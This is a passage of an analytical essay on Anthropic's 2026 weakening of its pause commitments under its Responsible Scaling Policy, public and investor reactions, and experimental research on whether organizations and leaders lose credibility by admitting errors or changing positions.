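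Anthropic had already loosened some of the rules. In October 2024, it doubled the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and admitted that its latest round had finished three days late. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to design the tests for each level before building models that reached the level below. On 14 May 2025, it decided that level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it activated level 3 for the first time that month. Anthropic recorded these changes in the policy's changelog and gave reasons for each.

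The policy also had some success in getting Anthropic to build safeguards. To meet level 3, the company built programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It found all of level 3's requirements affordable, so the promise had not yet forced it to choose between a safeguard and its competitive position.

### What Anthropic removed, and what it kept

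Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it divided its safety measures into a plan for itself and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations "unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that can dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't steal or misuse it, and that the developer's chief executive couldn't get around the rules for using it. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all of its important AI development work, test how Claude behaves and publish what it finds. This plan is mostly a list of tasks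 and not a result to achieve, as the recommendation is, so Anthropic could complete it and still have a model that it couldn't protect.

Part of the plan is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and that are explicitly not "hard commitments". Anthropic has met several of them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That goal was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

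Other parts of the policy remain binding. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot, an outside reviewer with no financial stake in Anthropic must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic may not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. Anthropic also kept its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

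Anthropic kept a duty to delay, but only in certain circumstances. The duty applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation when safeguards lag | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until the safety case is strong or the lead is gone |
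| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Pause, apart from an escape clause in a footnote | No duty to delay |

The last row matters most. A company has little to fear from waiting if it is far ahead or if its rivals are all careful. Anthropic would be most tempted to cut corners in a close race against a careless rival, so the original promise was most valuable in that case, but it no longer applies there.

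### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing is a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, it said, those others would set the pace of AI development, and the company that stopped would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

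Anthropic said it had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous line, which would help persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and companies release stronger models before such studies finish.

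The higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the pause and defined levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it would always pass, but it rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

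Anthropic was blunter in its statement to Business Insider, where, according to Firstpost, it attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Competitive pressure, the Wall Street Journal's explanation, was therefore also one of Anthropic's stated reasons.

Amodei continued to defend the thinking behind the change in his November essay. He called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

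### Can competition excuse a broken promise?

The obvious objection is that competition was the reason to make the promise. A commitment to pause is unnecessary when pausing wouldn't put the company at a disadvantage, so if the company can drop it because rivals are catching up, it protects the public only when it isn't needed. Anthropic can't really claim to have been surprised by the competition. It had rivals in 2023, stressed that it was acting without them, and later said it had expected the higher levels to be difficult or impossible to reach alone. It had hoped that governments would step in by then.

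A defender can answer that a rule helps nobody once it has stopped reducing risk. If a pause by Anthropic would hand the lead to a more careless company, keeping the promise might make people less safe. Defenders can also argue that it is better to change the policy openly than to keep an impressive promise the company doesn't intend to follow.

This is a good defense of Anthropic's honesty in February, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have dropped the promise. The harm from pausing while rivals continued was a forecast, and a company that wants to keep going has an obvious motive to believe it. Anthropic could also have waited until it had to choose whether to pause, then named the rival that led it to continue. Outsiders would have learned much more, but Anthropic would have had to decide under greater pressure.

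A better argument for the new arrangement is that a conditional promise can influence rivals in a way that an unconditional one can't. Suppose two companies would both like to slow down, but only together. If the first will stop regardless, the second can keep going and take the lead. If the first will stop only when the second does, the second has a reason to stop. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors works a bit like this.

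The condition is very hard to meet. Anthropic needs strong evidence that *all* competitors at the frontier can make a good case for safety, so a single reckless company frees it from the duty. Anthropic also has to judge what is happening inside other companies, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the condition holds. In a hypothetical case with four serious competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it is only about 24%. Each additional competitor lowers that chance.

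If companies can only slow down together, as Anthropic argues in its defense, then it should be working hard for laws that would make them do so, and it has less excuse than others for supporting weak ones. Amodei's November essay proposes such laws, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself, but CAIS accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. A draft bill by the company leaked in October, and Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the main existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than no bill at all, given how many state laws it would have overridden.

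### Why a promise is harder to take back than a belief

When Soares lost hope in MIRI's research, the honest thing was to say so. Beliefs should follow the evidence, and MIRI had never said it would keep believing in the project regardless. But a promise is supposed to last even after the person who made it changes their mind, since otherwise others could learn from it only what that person currently intends. An organization that withdraws a promise therefore has to explain more than that it has learned something new, which would be enough to explain a change of belief.

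People who relied on the promise also need time to adjust, but Anthropic announced version 3.0 and put it into effect on the same day. Under the new policy, the board can change the rules again after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Even three months' notice would have let people object, resign or ask for a law while the old rule still applied.

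No law clearly replaced the commitment. Anthropic is proud that its policy influenced rules in California, New York and the European Union. But as Anthropic describes them, these rules require companies to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is much less than requiring them to pause.

Anthropic seems to recognize the difference for its new goals. It wrote that it would try not to make its Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" the goals. This standard is sensible, but the February revision comes close to failing it, because one reason for dropping the old requirements was that the company might be unable to meet them. It may also matter whether the public sees such a change as a moral failure or a practical adjustment, and experimenters have compared how people judge the two.

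### Early reactions

Some people doubted Anthropic's commitment to pause long before the company dropped it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum critique of the company, had argued that Anthropic's board and trust were weak and open to investors' influence, and that nobody outside the company knew how it would decide to pause. The critic expected fundraising and competition to matter more than formal rules. Anthropic's statement to Business Insider has since shown that prediction to be at least partly right.

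In February, Zvi reported that some of those who accused Anthropic of breaking its word now considered every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. They also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic's policy had been the model for other companies, so breaking the commitment may make them less willing to make their own than if Anthropic had never made one.

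Within six weeks, Anthropic responded to one concern, that the policy's wording was unclear. On 2 April, it added a sentence clarifying that it was still free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. But nobody had doubted that a company may stop its own work, and the new sentence doesn't specify when Anthropic would pause, which is what critics wanted to know.

By summer, the change looked like part of a trend. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, noted in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. "Boy oh boy has that changed," the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios for its 7 July article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The other companies' reversals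 support Anthropic's claim that the pressure was real, but they also make voluntary pledges look less reliable.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The largest public protest came nine months after the revision, on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It launched with about 90 names, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories by CAIS's own count (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), though anyone could sign through the website.

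The statement's first complaint is that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and yet "races to build it first". The weakened pledges come up only in a subordinate clause of the next sentence, so the statement doesn't show that a thousand people were angry about the pause. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS, in its announcement, accused Anthropic of pitching self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning of its dangers, of dropping its pause commitments in February, and of lobbying against strong safety laws.

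The signatories would also disagree about what Anthropic should have done. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, probably does not object to the loss of the pause commitment. The leaders of several PauseAI groups, who want everyone to stop, signed too. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but share a fear of a company that thinks its own dominance is for the greater good. Because people with such different aims signed it, the statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it does little to show what caused that distrust.

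Soares, MIRI's president, was one of the signatories and also criticized Anthropic separately. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argued that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence on the grounds that others would do it less safely has a duty to do everything possible to change the situation. He also accused Amodei of dodging a television interviewer's question about whether AI could kill everyone. Soares would presumably make these criticisms even if Anthropic had fully kept its 2023 policy. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, also complained mainly about the race.

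The clearest complaint about the reversal itself is the signatories' claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced on its website with a long explanation of what hadn't worked. It fits the smaller changes of 2025 better, though Anthropic logged those too. Ordinary customers and investors may never have heard of any of these changes, but that doesn't mean Anthropic hid them.

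In his November essay, Amodei denied that the "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He acknowledged "many mistakes", but thought the company's record showed that its strategy was right, and wrote that it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is a general answer to people who distrust Anthropic, but someone who objects to the withdrawn promise would want to know which of its current commitments it would keep if that meant losing revenue or part of its lead.

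### Investors and customers

Investors did not seem troubled by the change. Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed 17% above it on a day when American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

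Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether breaking the promise harmed the company, because investors and the public wanted different things from that promise. Someone worried about a catastrophe would see a binding commitment to stop work as a protection, while a shareholder would see a risk that the company might one day stop making new products. Investors may have ignored the February change or welcomed it, and either way the share price doesn't measure whether people trust Anthropic's word. It also can't show what the company would have been worth if it had kept the promise, which might have been nearly as much.

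There is less evidence about how customers reacted. Anthropic has announced an alliance with the accounting firm KPMG that makes Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. A firm that size presumably cares about reliability and data security, but it has little reason to choose software based on how the supplier would respond to a hypothetical bioweapon. Customers could therefore remain happy with Anthropic even if safety researchers stopped believing it.

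### A pause without a promise

In the same month as the listing, Anthropic came close to the kind of situation its old policy was written for. On 10 November, it told American regulators that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

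Anthropic's 2025 rules had a similar threshold, which required safeguards for AI that dramatically speeds up the development of more powerful AI. The old promise might therefore have become hard to keep for the first time within months. It also might not have applied in November, because Anthropic was judging models that it hadn't finished. Under version 3.0, whether Anthropic has to delay depends on how close its competitors are and how careful they have been.

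On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicico (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did this even though it had withdrawn its promise to pause, had just sold shares to the public, and had good commercial reasons to continue.

Anthropic's pause on releases is the best evidence so far for its claim that it still takes the risks seriously. It should change the minds of people who assumed in February that the company would never let safety interfere with business. But the 2023 promise also covered training, and a company can learn a lot from a powerful model without releasing it. The pause is also voluntary, so Anthropic can presumably end it when it chooses. Under the old rules, outsiders could have asked which required safeguard was missing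 and whether Anthropic had built it yet.

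## Does admitting error or changing position cost credibility?

Psychologists and political scientists have run dozens of experiments on how people judge someone who admits a mistake or changes position. Participants usually think better of a person who admits a factual error than of one who denies it. They are harder on leaders who change position, especially if the leader had called the old position a matter of principle. Almost all of the experiments are about individuals, most of them fictional, so they are only a rough guide to how people will judge organizations like MIRI or Anthropic.

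### Scientists who admit a mistake

MIRI's 2020 announcement is most like the case of a scientist whose published result doesn't hold up. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine such a case. In the scenario, an independent lab repeats an experiment twice, finds no effect and concludes that the original result was probably a fluke. The original scientist then posts either "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or a statement that the effect is still real. Participants answered 15 questions about the scientist, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a worse reputation.

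A colleague who admitted the error scored 2.09 and one who stood firm scored 2.38, a gap of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary). Psychologists usually call that a medium-sized effect. The largest effect of admitting the error was to reduce suspicion about the original study. Admitting it made no clear difference to answers to social questions, such as whether participants would want to collaborate with the scientist.

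Other participants imagined that the failed result was their own and predicted how their colleagues would react. They expected an average score of 2.87, much worse than the 2.24 that participants gave for somebody else's failure, and thought that admitting the error would hardly matter. Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the damage. But the participants who judged a colleague reported what they themselves would think, and people may be less forgiving than they believe.

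Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, put similar questions to 4,786 American adults. Everyone first rated a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, then rated X again after each of eight scenarios for what happened next. The table shows how X's ratings changed in four of these scenarios, in standard deviations.

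| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to repeat the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to repeat the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing the failure helped X's reputation for ability as much as being right did, and helped X's reputation for ethics more. X's reputation also improved if somebody else found the problem and X agreed that the result might be wrong. *Facets of Trust in Science* reports a similar experiment, in which participants gave the highest ratings to a researcher who shared methods and data online.

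These results may be a little too encouraging. The same people rated every sequel, so they could easily guess what the study was testing and give the answer that sounded right. People can also sincerely admire something in a survey that they don't reward at work. Ebersole and colleagues also surveyed 313 psychology researchers, who gave similar ratings. But these researchers thought a scientist with exciting, uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring, certain results, even though they said they themselves ought to be more like the second.

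*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* interprets the same survey more pessimistically and suggests that scientists may be right to fear a failed replication. X's ratings fell when another researcher couldn't repeat the work and X criticized the attempt. Scientists can apparently make up for this loss if they respond well.

### Admission or silence?

Both of these experiments compare admitting a mistake mainly with denying or dismissing it, but an organization can often say nothing instead. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) included that option. In part of its second experiment, 288 German-speaking participants read an interview with a psychologist about one of his old studies. He said he had no doubts about the findings, said he had some doubts, or didn't mention the matter. Participants then rated him from 1 to 6.

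| What he said about his old findings | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of his future work |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had no doubts | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Nothing | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He had some doubts | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |

The psychologist lost trust by insisting that he was right, but voicing doubts gained him almost none, since the small differences between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

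In a later study by Fetterman and a colleague, participants read about a scientist whose finding another team had failed to replicate. They rated the scientist as more expert, honest and well-meaning when the scientist admitted the error than when the scientist declined to comment, according to the University of Houston's *Common*.

The two results probably differ because Altenmüller's readers had no reason to suspect the old findings until the psychologist raised doubts himself, while Fetterman's readers had just learned that something was wrong.

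An organization that admits an error can look less competent but more honest, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose readers think the organization is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that a competent one would make the error 20% of the time and an incompetent one 60% of the time. Learning of the error lowers their estimate that it is competent from 50% to 25%. Suppose they also think it is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that an honest organization would admit the error 60% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time. An admission then raises their estimate that it is honest from 50% to 75%.

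When an organization reveals a hidden error, people trust its competence less but its honesty more. If the error is already public, the organization has already lost that trust in its competence, so it can only gain by admitting what happened. The risk of losing that trust may be why organizations are so tempted to make unannounced revisions when nobody outside has noticed a problem.

Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers thought a science blogger who admitted an error was less expert but had more integrity. Readers did not think less of the expertise of the psychologist in their own first experiment, and they suggest this was because he attributed his doubts to better knowledge of research methods. The blogger had only corrected an overstatement, which might have seemed careless. The reason for an error may therefore affect trust in competence as much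 as the admission does.

Plans to do better had a more reliable effect than self-criticism. In another part of the second experiment, a psychologist discussed reforms meant to make research more dependable. Participants rated his integrity and benevolence at 4.98 if he planned to adopt the reforms, 4.38 if he was undecided and 4.03 if he refused. In the first experiment, promising to adopt many of the reforms rather than some made no difference. Unlike real supporters, though, participants couldn't wait to see whether he kept his word.

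### What happens to a scientist's other work

Citations give a more realistic test of credibility than ratings of an imaginary person. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined how citations to scientists' earlier papers changed after a journal retracted one of their later ones. It compared each earlier paper with others in the same field that had been cited at almost the same rate before the retraction. The main analysis covered 667 retractions and about 45,000 earlier papers, none of which had been retracted.

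Lu and colleagues found that when researchers had a paper retracted and had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers received on average 6.9% fewer citations a year than comparison papers. The gap grew to 12.5% after five years or more. They found no significant loss for the earlier papers of researchers who had reported the problem. The retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its yearly citations whether or not its researchers had reported the problem.

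This is the best evidence that admitting an error protects the rest of a person's work, but it doesn't prove that the admission was the cause. Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may be more innocent than those reported by others. A scientist who finds a contaminated sample is likely to tell the journal, while one who invented the data is likely to wait until someone else notices. Readers would have good reason to treat the two differently even if they never learned who reported the problem.

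A retraction is also an unusually clear judgment against a paper. *Self-correction in science* reports that retracted papers lose more than half of their citations, whereas a failed replication seems to reduce citations much less, or not at all. Most strategy reversals are closer to a failed replication, since no journal or court declares the old strategy wrong.

### Leaders who change position

Political scientists usually compare a leader who changed position with one who never did, and the leader who changed tends to do worse. In *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016) gave participants a short biography of a fictional state representative running for Congress. In some versions he had switched sides on abortion, either one year or 20 years earlier. In some versions of a second experiment, he had instead switched on the retirement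 age, nuclear power or sending troops to fight Islamic State. Participants said how likely they would be to vote for him and whether he seemed honest enough for the job. The damage varied by issue, and an old switch did less harm than a recent one.

Participants also cared about the direction of the change. On abortion and Islamic State, they clearly preferred a Jones who had switched to their view over one who had always held the opposite view. Yet Doherty, Dowling and Miller concluded that politicians who change position may still lose support overall unless a large majority favors the new position.

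Simple algebra shows how both can be true. Suppose a politician who switches positions gains *g* points with everyone who likes the new position, loses *g* points with everyone who preferred the old one, and loses another *c* points with everybody because the switch looks inconsistent. If a share *s* of the public likes the new position, the average change is *g*(2*s* − 1) − *c*. The politician comes out ahead only if *s* is greater than 1/2 + *c*/(2*g*). If *c* is half of *g*, for example, more than 75% of the public has to like the new position.

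Strong support for a new position can make up for the lack of a majority. Doherty and his colleagues estimated that Jones would lose 0.229 points on their scale for switching positions on abortion if half the public supported the new position and half opposed it. They estimated that he would lose almost nothing if 40% strongly supported it, 40% mildly opposed it and the rest didn't care.

Leaders risk losing more credibility by changing a position if they first defended it on moral grounds. Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt tested this in 15 studies with nearly 6,000 participants, as Fradera (2018) reports in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*. In one study, nearly 800 people read a statement by a member of Congress about the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician argued either from justice or from practical concerns such as cost, then later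 changed sides and gave a reason. Participants thought the politicians who had begun with a moral argument were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had begun with a practical one. Even people who agreed with the new position tended to see the change as hypocritical.

The evidence that changing position makes leaders seem hypocritical is much stronger than the evidence that it loses them support. Fritz notes in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that the moral leaders seemed significantly more hypocritical in 11 of the 15 studies, but less effective in only 5 of 15 and less worthy of support in 3 of 5. People may well consider a leader hypocritical and still support them. Fradera describes the overall effect as modest.

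Real voters seem to make a similar distinction. According to Fritz, the political scientist Margit Tavits studied 23 democracies across a 40-year period and found that voters tolerated shifts on practical matters such as the economy but judged shifts on matters of principle more harshly.

In *The Reputational Impact of Wrongness Admission by a Politician*, Henderson, Evans and colleagues (2026) presented 736 people with made-up stories about fictional politicians or about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants rated a politician who admitted a factual error as warmer, more competent and more deserving of support than one who refused, and neither side's party loyalties made a significant difference. This is compatible with the results on changed positions, because Henderson's politicians had already got something wrong and could only admit it or refuse to, whereas the Mark Jones who kept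 his position had nothing to admit.

Gooch (2022), in *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop*, surveyed Americans online about a candidate who changed position on immigration after taking office. The change lowered support for the candidate, but the drop could be smaller if the media or another unelected group also attacked the candidate. Some participants may have felt that the attack was unfair, or that the candidate had already been punished for the change.

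### What do people infer from a change?

People can take the same change of position as a sign of honesty, poor judgement, weak conviction or opportunism. If they know almost nothing else, they may assume weakness. Fritz describes a 1979 experiment in which psychology students read the answers a stranger had given to the same survey on two occasions. They judged strangers whose answers had changed to be more indecisive, less reliable and worse leaders than those whose answers hadn't. The students didn't know why the answers had changed, so they couldn't tell whether the stranger had thought carefully about them.

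An admission is better evidence of honesty if a dishonest organization would be unlikely to make it. In the made-up example above, admitting the error raised the estimated probability that the organization was honest to 75%, because few dishonest organizations would have done so. If the admission had also benefited the organization, perhaps half of the dishonest ones would have made it, and the estimate would have risen only to about 55%. An organization that changes course in a way that suits its interests therefore gets less credit for candor, even if it is telling the truth.

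Certainty makes a later change look worse. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy* describes research led by Jacob Teeny, who found that people call someone a hypocrite partly because the contradiction surprises them. Someone who confidently announces that dogs are the best pets and then adopts a kitten can seem hypocritical, though nothing moral is at stake. SPSP's *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?* recommends becoming known as a person who changes their mind when given good arguments, so that a change is less surprising. Organizations might therefore benefit from saying early what would make them change course.

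An explanation can help a leader who changes position in two ways, according to PoliSciData's summary of two large experiments by Joshua Robison. It can persuade people that the new position is right or that the leader had a good motive for changing. It is harder to persuade people of a good motive if the leader obviously benefits. Kreps and her colleagues found that a dramatic experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, made a leader who changed sides seem braver but didn't remove the impression of hypocrisy.

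Fetterman and Sassenberg describe older experiments in which onlookers thought less of a person who gave way in a brief argument, but the winner of the argument thought more of that person. An organization that takes its critics' advice may therefore please those critics and still look weak to other people.

### Predictions for three kinds of reversal

Judging by the experiments on scientists, an organization that openly admits a failed research program will do better than one that denies the failure, and probably no worse than one that stays silent. MIRI reported its own failure before outsiders could discover it, much as Researcher X did by publishing a failed attempt to repeat the result. But unlike X, MIRI didn't let other people see the failed work, so it should expect a smaller gain. It also had no replacement plan to announce, and Altenmüller's participants gave more credit for plans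 than for doubts.

Lu's results suggest that MIRI's earlier papers probably kept their standing after the admission. Comparing citations to logical induction and similar work with citations to matched papers would test this, but MIRI published so few papers that the answer would be imprecise. Neither the experiments nor the citations address Garfinkel's complaint about Yudkowsky's forecasting record, which a reader can share while admiring Yudkowsky for admitting his mistakes.

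Revising career advice should harm credibility less, because advice about where to work is largely a practical judgement and people seem fairly relaxed about practical changes. They should like a change even more if it moves toward their own view, which fits the thanks 80,000 Hours received from critics for its new OpenAI label. The critics were thankful for a modest improvement, much as Altenmüller's participants gave a few reforms as much credit as many. But 80,000 Hours never plainly said that its old advice was wrong, so the findings on admitting error mostly don't apply to it.

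The experiments are less useful for predicting the reaction to 80,000 Hours' narrower focus on AI. By Doherty's logic, people who already prioritized AI should have welcomed the change, but some criticized it. These critics agreed with 80,000 Hours but lost a general career service they valued, whereas a voter who agrees with Mark Jones gets a representative closer to their views.

Research on leaders who threaten another country and then back down is more relevant to a withdrawn promise than research on admitted error, which has little bearing on it. A threat, like Anthropic's original policy, publicly commits someone to make a sacrifice if a certain thing happens. Fritz reports that the political scientist Michael Tomz surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that some would withdraw support from a leader who didn't follow through, because they thought backing down hurt the country's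 credibility.

A good explanation can reduce that penalty. In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, a fictional president lost significantly less support if he explained that backing down was in the nation's interest. But as Fritz points out, the experiment's scenario made it clear that the president had made the right decision. Anthropic gave a similar explanation, but nobody could assure its audience that it was correct.

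Anthropic's case also had nearly every feature that makes a change look bad. The company had presented the promise as part of its mission, had stated it firmly and stood to gain commercially by dropping it. The experiments therefore predict accusations of hypocrisy, which Anthropic received. They are weaker evidence that the company would lose support, and they give no basis for predicting how investors would react.

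### Imaginary scientists and real organizations

Researcher X is fictional and has no past, enemies or funders. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change if X already had a reputation, or if rival camps had formed around the finding. MIRI and Anthropic already have reputations, and rival camps have formed around their positions. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, which encourages scientists to share their failures, also warns that people might react differently on politically sensitive topics. Henderson's experiments with stories about Biden and Trump offer some reassurance on that point, but those stories were also invented and concerned only factual errors.

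Fritz has a related objection to the studies of leaders. People normally judge whether a change of mind is sincere by watching someone's manner and behavior over time, and a few paragraphs of text leave out nearly all of that. Real audiences had months to compare what Anthropic said in February with what it did next, including its pause on releases in November. They might end up more trusting or more suspicious than someone who had read only the announcement.

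Most participants also judge only one change, and they do so minutes after reading about it. Lu and colleagues found larger citation losses for authors with several retractions, so the second or third reversal may damage credibility more than the first. Participants also have to pay attention, and Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 of the 521 people who completed their first experiment because they had misunderstood what the psychologist said. Busy supporters are probably even more likely to miss an admission, in which case it can neither help nor harm the organization.

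When an organization admits an error, it is also unclear who is admitting it. A scientist who says "I was wrong" is taking back their own claim. But Bourgon announced the failure of a project that Soares and Yudkowsky had led, and at 80,000 Hours, Koehler rewrote a review by Hilton. Readers might give less credit to someone who corrects a colleague's mistake, or they might take the correction as a sign of a healthy organization that doesn't depend on one person's pride. Tavits's work on elections suggests that the difference between practical and principled changes may apply to political parties as well as individuals. Experiments on how donors treat nonprofits that publish their failures would be more useful, but they are hard to find.

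The largest gap is probably that participants have nothing to lose. Even in an experiment, opinions move more easily than intentions. In Altenmüller's second experiment, what the psychologist said about his old findings explained about 15% of the variation in ratings of his integrity and benevolence, but only 4% of the variation in people's willingness to engage further with his research. Donating money or accepting a job is a much bigger step than that. A MIRI donor, or someone who joined OpenAI because of 80,000 Hours, has already borne the consequences of the old mistake and has to decide whether to rely on the same people again. That could make them angrier than a participant would be, or more reluctant to believe they had trusted the wrong people.
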